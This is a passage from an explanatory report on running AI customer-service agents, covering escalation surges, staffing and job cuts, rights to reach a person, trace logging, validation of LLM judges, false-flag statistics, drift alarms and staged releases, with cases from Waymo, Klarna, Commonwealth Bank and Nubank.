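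The escalation rate can rise by much more than two percentage points, because every conversation depends on the same model and tools. Suppose the delivery lookup stops working and 10% of conversations need it. If the agent escalates all of those and 5% of the rest, the rate reaches 14.5%, or 5,800 cases an hour, and the bank would need 580 employees to keep up. A human support team that lost the same system would have the same backlog of unsolved cases, but it would at least have enough people to talk to every customer.

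### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had such a surge on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply.

In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) says the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

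Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to have counted stops as cars when it reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, which fits SFCTA's count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

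At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood said at a hearing that the law requires an answer within 30 seconds (The Voice of San Francisco).

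Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company wrote its confirmation rules out of caution during its early deployment. Such a rule adds little work with a few dozen cars. By February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote employees on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is plenty when cars ask at different times. If all 829 cars had asked at once and each reply took a minute, 70 employees would have needed about 12 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

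Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests. Its product director told the hearing that it can also mark a region as blacked out, and that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This will shorten the queue, but it removes a human check in the unusual conditions Waymo created it for. Whether that is safe depends on how often employees had been telling cars not to go, and Waymo doesn't give that figure in its accounts of the outage. It does report that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, which is some evidence that they can manage them. Mahmood also wanted Waymo to have more staff and to be able to call in many more in an emergency.

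### What to do during a surge

A bank should decide in advance what it will do when its queue starts to grow, because a plan made after that point will come too late.

The quickest remedy is usually to narrow the agent's scope so that it stops producing cases nobody can solve. If the delivery lookup is down, the agent should save customers' requests, as in any other outage, and transfer only those who have another reason to speak to someone. Waymo did something similar when it stopped taking passengers.

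Callbacks free customers from waiting on the line, but they only postpone the work. After a two-hour surge, the bank would have 1,400 calls to return. With 70 more employees, it could make them in under two hours, so the callback time it promises should depend on how many people it can find. Fraudsters often pretend to be a customer's bank, so it is safer to place the call through the bank's app, where the customer can check that it is real.

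The bank can also take urgent cases first. With 210 employees working, one finishes a case about every 1.7 seconds, so a customer at the front of the queue waits almost no time even when everyone is busy. If 5% of the 2,800 cases are urgent, serving them first adds little to the wait for others. Recognising urgent cases is harder, because an agent might file "my card never came and there are payments on it" as a delivery question. Fixed rules for signs such as an unrecognised payment would catch some of these cases. A company whose service can block an ambulance needs a separate line with its own staff.

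### Job cuts at Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

A company that has already let its staff go has a harder time handling surges. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a new AI voice bot, which it claimed had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*).

Even if the claim was right, it doesn't obviously support the cut. At six minutes a call, 2,000 calls take 200 hours, the work of five or six people on a 38-hour week. Each call would have to take about 50 minutes to occupy 45 people. The bank may have had other reasons, such as expecting calls to fall further.

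Staff said calls were rising. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to Australia's Fair Work Commission, and in August the bank reversed the job cuts. The bank told Information Age that it had not considered everything relevant and that the roles were not redundant. The union, which has an interest in the matter, says management admitted it had overlooked that the rise in calls would last for months.

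The bank kept automating after the reversal. By May 2026, about 84.6% of its self-service messaging conversations ended without leaving that channel, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. In July, Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* cited a Bloomberg report that an outsourcing company in Johannesburg had cut hundreds of the bank's chat support jobs as AI took over more conversations. The 2025 case therefore shows that the bank misjudged how many people it needed at the time, but it is weak evidence that the bank would always need them.

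Klarna, a Swedish payments company with 122 million active customers (Klarna (2026)), made bolder claims. According to OpenAI, which supplies the model, Klarna's assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month in 2024, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. It was said to do the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfy customers as well as people did, and cut the time to solve a problem from 11 minutes to under two. If employees had spent 11 minutes on each conversation, Klarna would have needed about 2,600 people, not 700. Either employees had been handling several chats at once, or many of the assistant's conversations were too short to need much work.

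By August 2024 Klarna had shed hundreds of jobs and expected to shed more (Reuters, *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount*, 2024). Complaints about service quality followed, and in May 2025 the company said it was hiring human agents again, according to Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*. The earlier satisfaction figure is consistent with this, because customers with simple questions can be happy with the assistant while those with difficult ones struggle to get help from a smaller staff.

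Klarna's later statements don't support the common claim that its experience proves AI can't replace support staff. In November 2025 it said its AI assistant did the work of more than 850 employees and had saved US$60 million (Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025)). In February 2026, Fortune (2026) gave the company's figure as 800 and reported that its chief executive expected the whole workforce to shrink from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of staff leave each year. These figures are all the company's own estimates. At that rate, the workforce would fall below 2,000 in about two years if Klarna hired nobody, so the plan leaves room for new employees. A company that shrinks this way doesn't choose who leaves, and it may lose the people who know how to solve the hardest cases.

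### Harder cases and less practice

As an agent takes over the simple requests, the average case that reaches an employee takes longer. Suppose 80% of a bank's cases take four minutes and the other 20% take 14, for an average of six. If the agent solves all the short ones, the average for employees rises to 14 minutes. If 2,000 cases an hour still reach employees, a plan based on six minutes would provide 200 people, but the work needs 467. Managers who judge staff by cases per hour would also conclude that everyone had become slower.

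The same change distorts comparisons between agents and people. On Nubank's measure of customer satisfaction, four of its five agents score between 1 and 10 points below expert employees, and the debt agent scores almost 24 points below. If the employees' scores come from cases that the agents couldn't finish, the gap on comparable cases is probably wider.

Employees who see only difficult cases have less chance to recover between them, and new staff have no easy ones to learn from. Employees may also forget procedures they will need when the agent fails. The clearest recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those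 they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

Evidence from customer support is more encouraging. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 support workers, some of whom had software that suggested replies. When the software unexpectedly failed, workers who had used it still performed better than they had before they got it, which suggests they had learned from it. But those workers were still handling ordinary conversations every day. If a company gives all its easy cases to AI agents, its employees lose that practice, so it could deliberately send some of those cases to people. For the bank, 200 four-minute cases an hour would occupy about 13 employees. This would keep staff in practice and let the bank learn how often they make mistakes.

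Employees who receive an escalated case may also receive the AI's assessment of it. At the Commonwealth Bank, the software stays in the background during sensitive conversations and supplies summaries and possible replies, iTnews reports. This saves time, but the agent escalates cases it couldn't resolve, so its suggestions for them are likely to be wrong more often than usual.

Training doesn't fully protect people from bad suggestions. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI critically. Doctors whose AI advice contained deliberate errors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice was correct. Some of that gap is the lost benefit of good advice, which the trial couldn't measure separately because it had no group without AI. Still, many of the doctors evidently failed to correct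 the errors, even though they had more time and expertise than an employee with a queue of customers.

A bank can reduce the risk that employees approve an agent's suggestions without checking them by showing employees the facts of a case first and the suggested decision only after they have recorded their own. This takes longer, so it makes sense mainly for refused credit, suspected fraud and large payments. For everything else, managers can test employees by planting wrong suggestions in training cases. Time pressure adds to the risk, because an employee with 1,400 people waiting has a strong reason to click "approve".

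### Rights to reach a person

The law sometimes requires a human decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by software if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan usually counts, but a wrong delivery estimate doesn't. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the customer can give their view, contest the result and have a person intervene.

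European regulators say in their guidance that, to satisfy this rule, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who approves whatever the software suggests doesn't satisfy it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that even a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Relying too much on the software can therefore break the law as well as harm customers.

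Article 22 doesn't help someone who merely wants to speak to a person. But under EU rules on financial services sold at a distance, which took effect on 19 June 2026, consumers can ask for a person when a company uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain a product. They can do this before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

Brazilian law, which covers most of Nubank's customers, is weaker on this point. It offers a review of decisions made by software alone, but the review doesn't have to involve a person because the president vetoed that requirement in 2019.

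Customers in the United States have no general right to reach a person. In July 2025, two senators introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would make companies disclose when a customer is talking to AI and transfer the customer to a person in the United States on request. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress in January 2027. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans in 2024 to let bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it has not issued a rule. From 1 January 2027, California will generally require companies that automate significant decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and housing, to let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. However, the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold.

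Spain's customer-service law, passed in December 2025, has some of the most specific requirements. Large companies and providers of essential services can't rely on automated systems alone and must connect callers to a person on request. They have to answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average, and have a year to comply. By the Erlang formula, the invented bank would need at least 206 employees to meet that target. With 210, it would answer more than 99% of requests in time in an ordinary hour, but if the escalation rate rose to 7%, about nine minutes later new callers would be waiting more than three minutes.

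## Monitoring live conversations and actions

To find errors that its agents never escalated, a company has to record what they do and check conversations that seemed to go well. At the start of 2026, few organisations had a reliable way to assess live output beyond error rates and response times, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026).

### What a trace records

A trace is the ordered record of everything that happened in one conversation. Suppose a customer of the hypothetical bank has lost her credit card, and the agent orders a replacement for her debit card instead. The table shows what the trace should contain.

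| Recorded item | In this case |
|---|---|
| Messages | The customer wrote that she had lost her credit card |
| Model input at each step | The instructions, the conversation so far and a list of her two cards |
| Model's choice | The card ending in 4417, which is the debit card |
| Tool calls and results | A replacement order for that card, which succeeded |
| Checks | The limits in code allowed the order, and the customer confirmed "your card ending in 4417" |
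| Versions | The model, the instructions, the routine and each tool |
| Outcome | No escalation, but she wrote again four days later |

Gupta and colleagues give separate version numbers to an agent's instructions, routines, reply templates and tool descriptions because each can change without the others. An engineer can then see which one changed before a fault appeared. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an open standard, defines a common format for recording agent calls.

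### Finding the faulty step

Every tool in this example worked. The model chose the wrong card, and a log that recorded only whether each call succeeded would not show this error.

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested whether five language models could detect failures in traces and locate their origin. In these traces, one component selects a valid reference to the wrong record, later components act on it correctly, and a final check finds that the wrong record has changed. With full traces, the models identified the step where the fault began in 34% to 97% of cases. With traces that kept little more than event types, statuses and links between steps, they detected almost every failure but located its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. When the researchers removed only the record of which reference each component had selected, accuracy in locating the origin fell to zero for all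 five models. The traces are synthetic and contain only one family of faults, so the percentages probably won't carry over to a bank. But a company that wants to explain failures clearly has to log the agent's choices as well as the status of its calls.

Failures from real agent runs are harder to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs on research and programming tasks. Their best method for reading a finished trace identified the responsible component in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. Without the model's inputs and the description of the system, it identified the step in only 17%. Re-running the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%. For these results, the method was given the correct answer to the task, which a support team often doesn't have. Without that answer, step accuracy fell from 30%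 to 26%.

Later results are mixed. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its best method identified the exact step that caused a failure in 50% of cases. In *ReCast* (2026), three current models that checked traces one step at a time found it in 11% to 32% of cases. A support agent that makes three tool calls should be easier to diagnose than these systems. Even so, a model's diagnosis is better used as a list of possible causes for an engineer to check than as a reason to change the agent.

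### How "Evidence-in-the-Loop" uses traces

Wu and colleagues built their customer-service system for a financial platform as a fixed sequence of stages, which makes faults easier to locate. The software searches for help articles, a ranking model sorts them, fixed rules add facts about the customer's case, and a language model chooses an article, asks a question or proposes a transfer. The trace records the result of each stage. If the right article never appeared in the search results, the fault lies in the search or the help pages. If it appeared but ranked 30th, the fault lies in the ranking model. If it ranked first but the language model chose another article, the fault lies in that final choice.

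The team applied this to 309 past questions. The search put the right article among its top 50 results 97% of the time, but the ranking model placed it first only 56% of the time. The language model then chose correctly 81% of the time. Replacing it with GPT-4o changed the result by less than one percentage point, so the team retrained the ranking model instead. The retrained model ranked the right article first for 28 of 37 questions it had not seen, up from 21.

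The effect on whole conversations was smaller. In a sealed set of 200 conversations, the share handled correctly rose from 86.5% to 88.5%, a difference of four. Training the language model further on corrected past failures raised the share to 92.5%. After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of 1,508 conversations correct, compared with 79.0% of 1,508 from the older system. Customers reached the two systems through different entry points and were not randomly assigned, so some of that gap may come from easier questions.

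This system uses traces to build queues of cases for people to review and sets of past conversations that engineers replay to test each proposed fix. Traces never change the live agent directly. This is slower than letting the agent learn from its own logs, but it prevents one bad week of conversations, or an attacker with many accounts, from teaching it a wrong rule.

Much of the review happens during ordinary support work. When the agent transfers a case, the employee sees the articles the agent considered and marks the correct one. This produces labels with little extra work, but only for cases that reached an employee, so the company still has to review a sample of the rest.

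### Checks, judges and outcomes

Limits in code and checking models such as Muse's Sentinel monitor actions before they take effect and can stop them. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) argues against using an LLM judge for this, because the judge may give different verdicts on the same action, adding to the agent's own unpredictability. A company should also count the actions its checks block, since a sudden rise often means that the agent has changed.

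An LLM judge can instead score conversations after they end. It can assess things that code can't, such as whether the agent explained a fee correctly. If a judgement cost one cent, scoring all of the bank's traffic would cost US$10,000 a day, about twice what the bank expected to lose to errors in an ordinary month. Scoring a sample is therefore enough to monitor routine quality, but full coverage makes more sense for actions that can do serious harm.

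Outcome signals are later events, such as a customer writing again about the same problem, complaining, or disputing a charge, or an employee reversing a transaction. They don't depend on a model's assessment, and they can reveal errors that a model judge would miss because the trace looks normal. But they arrive days or weeks after the error and don't cover customers who never notice it.

### How Nubank validated its judges

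Nubank uses LLM judges mainly to compare versions of its agents before release, but a judge for live traffic needs the same validation. For the card-delivery agent, three operations analysts labelled each conversation pass or fail on a specific question and explained why. Nubank treated the majority vote as the correct label.

The first written rubrics were short. One, about 12 lines long, had the judge check whether the agent had collected a full delivery address. It wrongly failed conversations in which the customer didn't need a new card or had confirmed the address on file. Nubank then used an automatic optimiser called GEPA, in which a stronger model rewrites the rubric based on the judge's mistakes and the analysts' explanations. With the new version, about 80 lines long, the judge first checks whether the customer needs a replacement, whether the bank will mail a physical card and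 whether it will go to the address on file. Only then does the judge check whether the agent collected the details.

The table shows how often the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, matched the analysts on conversations held back for testing.

| What the judge checks | Always giving the most common label | First rubric | Optimised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card replacement failures | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
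| Collection of the address | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Concise replies | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The best score, 88.9% on the address test, means the judge labeled 24 of about 27 conversations correctly, while a judge that gave every conversation the same label would get 21. The paper's margins of error cover only variation between repeated runs and don't account for the small number of conversations. With so few, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 72% to 96%.

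Gupta and colleagues also measured whether different models reach the same verdicts. Simple agreement overstates this, because two judges who pass almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Zhang, Wang and Lei's *Catching One in Five* (2026), two people looked for defects in 80 conversations and agreed on 72, or 90%. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, so they would agree on 74% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61.

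On the card-replacement test, the kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini was 0 under the first rubric because GPT-4.1-mini gave every conversation the same label. It rose to 0.745 with the optimised rubric, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right. On the same test, GPT-4.1-mini still disagreed with the analysts in 18% of cases. If a rubric omits the rule that a new address requires an extra identity check, every model that follows the rubric will pass conversations that skip the check, and kappa could be 1. The paper gives no kappa for agreement among the analysts, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from unclear cases.

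### Defects that the rubric had no place for

Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, people found 23 distinct defects, while the automatic quality gate flagged none. Many of the defects spanned several messages. For example, a customer might add a milky drink, mention a dairy allergy, and then ask the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that scores only the last reply can't detect that the agent should have objected.

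The paper's data suggest that the judge noticed many defects but recorded them under the wrong category, although the title implies that it overlooks most of them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes described a problem with the cart or the order confirmation. The rubric had categories only for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge scored 113 of the 114 as brand-voice problems. The gate did not use the scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests.

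Zhang and colleagues propose giving the judge the cart's contents before and after each message, adding the missing categories, and connecting them to the gate. They haven't tested these changes or reported how many of the notes were correct. They generated the conversations automatically and included many difficult situations on purpose, so the miss rate may be lower in ordinary traffic.

### Why most flags are false

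Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a severe error. A judge has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the conversations with such an error, and a specificity of 98%, meaning it correctly passes 98% of the others. In a million conversations:

- 1,000 contain a severe error, and the judge flags 900 of them.
- 999,000 don't, and the judge flags 2% of them, or 19,980.
- The total is 20,880 flags, of which 900, or 4.3%, are real.

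The bank handles a million conversations a day. If an employee needed six minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take 261 people working eight-hour shifts, and 100 severe errors a day would still go unflagged. If the agent met the bank's target of one irreversible loss per million conversations, the judge would still produce about 20,000 flags a day, of which, on average, less than one a day would be correct.

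Having a second judge check the flags would remove few false ones, because two models with a kappa of 0.95 make mostly the same mistakes. If the second judge had the same error rates as the first but made independent mistakes, about 1,210 flags would remain, of which 810 would be real. Code works better where it can compare the agent's action with the bank's records, because it will almost never raise a false flag.

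### Estimating the true error rate

Even when most flags are false, the bank can estimate how common the error is. The flagged rate combines real and false flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

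In the example, this gives (2.088% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 0.1%, the correct rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

That uncertainty is a serious problem for rare errors. If the false-positive rate is really 2.1% but the bank assumes 2%, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.21%, and if it is really 1.9%, the estimate is negative. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the bank would need people to label about 75,000 conversations that contain no error. The formula is much more useful for common faults. If the same judge flags 12% of replies, the corrected figure is 11.4%, and a small mistake in the false-positive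 rate barely changes it.

The correction also depends on which model produced the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scores judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is no better than guessing. On biology exam questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using the same calibration for two models can make the weaker model look better, with high apparent confidence. The bank therefore has to measure its judge again whenever it changes the agent's model. If a judge never flags anything, as with the coffee brand's gate, no formula can recover the true rate.

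### Choosing which conversations people review

People have to review some conversations to find errors and to check the judge. Suppose the bank's analysts can review 1,000 a day. If there is one severe error per 1,000 conversations, a random daily sample would contain about one severe error.

Severe errors are more likely where the agent can do harm. About 50,000 of the bank's daily conversations involve an irreversible action. If 80% of the 1,000 severe errors occur in those conversations, reviewing 1,000 of them would find about 16 errors. The bank can also make the chance of review proportional to the amount of money involved, so that a payment of US$900 is 180 times as likely to be reviewed as a refund of US$5. Financial auditors select transactions to check in much the same way.

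Some reviews should still be random, because an agent can also make errors without taking any action, such as revealing another customer's balance or giving someone a wrong deadline. Suppose analysts review 800 conversations with an irreversible action each day, and 200 of the other 950,000. If they find 13 errors in the first sample, they can estimate about 810 errors a day in that group. If they find none in the second, then by the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or more than 14,000 errors a day. After a month with no errors in the second sample, that upper limit falls to about 475 a day.

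The bank has to weight these results before combining them. Each of the 800 reviewed conversations represents about 63 conversations, and each of the 200 represents 4,750. An unweighted average would make the agent look far worse than it is.

Reviewers miss errors too. When two people checked 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues, they disagreed eight times, and in seven of those cases one of them had missed a real defect. Having two people independently review the most serious cases would catch more errors and help the bank estimate how many it still misses.

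### Service metrics that mislead

The self-service rate is supposed to measure the share of customers whose problem the agent solved. Software can usually detect only whether an employee joined the conversation, so the rate also includes customers who gave up. Suppose the agent helps 70 of 100 customers, 10 give up and 20 reach an employee. The self-service rate is 80%. If the company then hides the option to ask for a person, and 10 more customers give up instead of reaching an employee, the rate rises to 90%, although the agent still helps only 70.

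A company can correct for this by subtracting customers who return with the same problem within a week, through any channel. It can also check the result directly. If a customer asked about the delivery of a card, the best evidence is that they later activated it.

Transferring hard requests to employees can raise an agent's satisfaction score substantially (see the section on escalation). Suppose 30% of requests are hard, and the agent satisfies 80% of customers with easy requests but only 40% of those with hard ones. Its average is 68%. If it transfers all the hard requests, its score rises to 80%, even though it handles the easy requests no better than before. The company should therefore report satisfaction for all customers who contacted it, including those the agent transferred, and compare the agent's scores only on similar requests.

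Customers also like some errors. Someone who receives a refund the bank didn't owe will probably give the agent a high rating. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends an alert when high satisfaction coincides with more leaks of personal data or more cases of users getting past safety filters. A bank could extend that alert to refunds that break its rules.

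### Drift and alarm thresholds

An agent's results can get worse even if the company changes nothing. Customers may start asking about a new product, a courier may change the format of its data, or the model's provider may update it. Engineers call such gradual or unannounced changes "drift".

To detect it, the company can compare this week's mix of requests with a baseline. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

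D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Here p is a category's current share of requests and q is its share in the baseline. If fee disputes rise from 5% to 10% of requests, and all other requests form one category, D is about 0.02. To interpret that number, the company has to learn how much D varies in ordinary weeks. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a simulation of 17 agents in which a well-calibrated threshold separated all seven drifted agents from the ten healthy ones. A different calibration method raised warnings for three healthy agents. The simulated drift was large, so the test shows little about subtle changes.

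A shift in requests may be harmless. To check whether the agent itself has changed, the company can run the same few hundred test conversations every day in a copy of the live system. Because the requests are identical, a drop in the success rate beyond normal variation must come from the model, the tools or the instructions.

A lower alarm threshold catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the bank normally receives 100 complaints an hour about the agent. If complaints arrive independently, an alarm set at 130 an hour will go off by chance about once every 18 days. The faulty update in the section on error budgets harmed about 840 customers an hour. If 5% of them complained within the hour, the bank would receive about 42 extra complaints, which would probably set off the alarm in the first hour.

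A fault one-tenth as common would add only four complaints an hour, too few to distinguish from chance. Over a week it would add about 700 to the usual 16,800, well above the random variation of about 130. But by then the fault would have harmed 14,000 customers. The bank therefore needs alarms that track complaints over several periods, and it also needs to check payments directly. It should compare each hour's complaints with the same hour in earlier weeks, because people complain less at night.

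Separate alarms for each product and group of customers can reveal faults that an overall average hides. But 100 alarms with this threshold would produce five or six false alerts a day, and employees would soon ignore them. The bank can set higher thresholds for small groups, or require two hours in a row above the threshold before an alarm goes off.

### Rolling back and telling customers

The bank should decide in advance which signals justify immediate action, because an employee who has to argue for a shutdown during an incident will usually wait too long. The table gives one possible set of rules.

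| Signal | Immediate action |
|---|---|
| One confirmed exposure of another customer's data | Turn off the tool or stored notes involved |
| Five confirmed irreversible losses in a day | Block all irreversible actions |
| Complaints above the threshold soon after an update | Return to the previous version |
| A sharp drop in the daily test with no update by the bank | Restrict the agent to lookups until engineers find the cause |

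If the bank averages one irreversible loss a day, five in one day is a sensible trigger for action, because chance alone would produce five or more about once every nine months. If the bank discovers only a third of its losses, it should act after three known losses in a day, which would be about as unusual.

A rollback, or return to the previous version, helps only if the new version caused the fault. If the provider changed the model or the courier changed its data, the old version will fail too. Engineers can usually tell quickly from the version numbers in the traces whether the failures began when one component changed. When they can't tell, turning off the affected tool is safer than rolling back.

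After stopping the fault, the bank still has to find and help the customers already harmed. The faulty update affected 5,000 people in six hours, but if 5% complained, the bank would know of only 250. It can find the others in the traces by selecting every conversation with the faulty version and comparing the account that received each payment with the one the customer confirmed. An LLM judge alone would be a poor way to choose whom to notify, because even with 98% specificity it would flag about 4,900 unaffected customers among the 250,000 who wrote during those hours.

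Customers need a notice when they have lost money, when someone else may have seen their data, or when they might still act on something false. It should state what happened, what the bank has corrected and what the customer has to do. For a small refund error that the bank has fixed, a line on the account statement is probably enough. Wrong information often causes harm later, so a prompt notice can prevent it. If an airline's agent has misstated a refund rule, as Air Canada's chatbot did to Jake Moffatt, the airline can search its traces for everyone who received the same answer and write to them before they buy a ticket.

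## Releasing and changing an agent in stages

When monitoring finds a fault, the number of customers already harmed depends largely on how many the faulty version served. A company can keep that number small by giving a new version few customers and few powers at first, then adding more of each as evidence accumulates. The table shows five stages the hypothetical bank could use.

| Stage | What the new version does | What must be true before the next stage |
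|---|---|---|
| Replay | Responds to past conversations in a copy of the system, where its actions have no effect | It passes the tests for every severity class, and engineers can explain each case that the current version handled better |
| Suggestions to staff | Drafts replies and actions that an employee sends, corrects or rejects | Employees rarely find a serious error, and they do find the errors that managers plant |
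| Canary release | Serves about 1% of customers | It has caused no irreversible loss or exposure of data, and complaints and repeat contacts are no higher than among other customers |
| Wider traffic | Serves 5%, then 25%, then all customers | The same results hold at each step, and there are enough staff for the cases it escalates |
| Wider powers | Gains one new write action or a higher limit | The new power has gone through the earlier stages itself |

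Replay can cover a whole day of traffic without affecting anyone, but the recording has no reply to a question the old version didn't ask. If the old version asked for a tracking number and the new one asks for a postcode, the customer's recorded replies no longer match the conversation. Replay is therefore most useful for comparing the next reply or tool call, and simulated customers are better for testing whole conversations.

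If employees send 98% of drafts unchanged in the second stage, the drafts may be good, or the employees may have stopped reading them. Checking whether employees catch the planted errors helps the bank tell which.

The bank should choose customers for the canary release at random and keep each one on the same version, so it can tell which version caused someone to write again. The bank tolerates one irreversible loss per million conversations, and a 1% canary handles 70,000 conversations a week. An agent that just meets the limit would cause a loss in only about 7% of weeks, so a single confirmed loss is a good reason to pause the release.

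Some problems appear only as traffic grows. Suppose the new version escalates 7% of conversations instead of 5%. In a busy hour, a 1% canary would add eight cases to the employees' queue, too few for anyone to notice. Releasing the new version to all customers would add 800, enough to cause the kind of backlog described in the section on staffing.

### Nubank's card-delivery agent

Nubank starts new versions with 1% to 5% of traffic while the team watches satisfaction, the self-service rate, escalations and errors. Gupta and colleagues don't say what results a version needs before it gets more traffic, but they describe the development of the card-delivery agent in some detail.

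The team used offline tests to rule out unpromising variants of that agent, then started each remaining one at 1%. The first, V0, had only the help articles and the transfer to a person. Later versions added the lookup and replacement tools, a routine based on the staff's procedures, and a way to detect frustration and offer a transfer early. Because the agent had been misusing tools and writing too much, the team also added rules for choosing between tools and limited the length of replies.

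Nubank measures satisfaction with the transactional net promoter score (tNPS). Right after a support conversation, customers rate how likely they are to recommend the service, normally from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6, so it can range from −100 to 100. A customer who moves from the 0–6 group to the 9–10 group counts twice, because the first percentage rises and the second falls. A gain of 37 points could therefore mean that 18.5% of customers made that move.

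The card-delivery agent gained 37 points, and its self-service rate rose by 29 percentage points. It still scored 10 points below expert staff. The table shows the live results, in points, for all five of Nubank's agents.

| Agent | Remaining gap below expert staff (tNPS) | Change in satisfaction (tNPS) | Change in self-service rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | 1.1 | +38.3 | +4.8 |
| Product explanation | 6.2 | +12.3 | −1.5 |
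| Credit limit | 7.1 | +4.5 | +7.5 |
| Card delivery | 10 | +37 | +29 |
| Debt management | 23.6 | +40 | +2.9 |

The card agent's self-service rate rose too, so transferring more hard cases to people probably doesn't explain its gain in satisfaction. Some of the 37-point gain over V0 reflects a weak starting point, because V0 couldn't find a customer's card. Almost any agent with a delivery lookup would have pleased customers more.

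Debt management had the largest gain and the largest remaining gap with staff. If the staff's score didn't change, the earlier system scored almost 64 points below them. Customers who can't pay a loan may prefer to talk to a person, or the agent may handle their cases badly, and the score can't show which. It also can't show how often any of the five agents made a harmful mistake, because a customer can give a 10 to an agent that has just sent their new card to the wrong address.

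### Do offline scores predict live results?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a company with good offline tests can predict how customers will respond to a new version. Their evidence is a chart of versions V0 to V10 of a card-delivery agent. It compares the change in each version's average failure rate, as scored by LLM judges, with the change in customer satisfaction. V8 and V10 cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points and had the largest gains in satisfaction, while V6 barely improved on either measure.

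The pattern is encouraging, but ten comparisons with a baseline are too few to establish it firmly. The paper calls the correlation strong without giving a figure. If it were 0.8, a standard 95% interval for ten versions would run from about 0.34 to 0.95. That interval also assumes the versions are independent, but they were built on one another.

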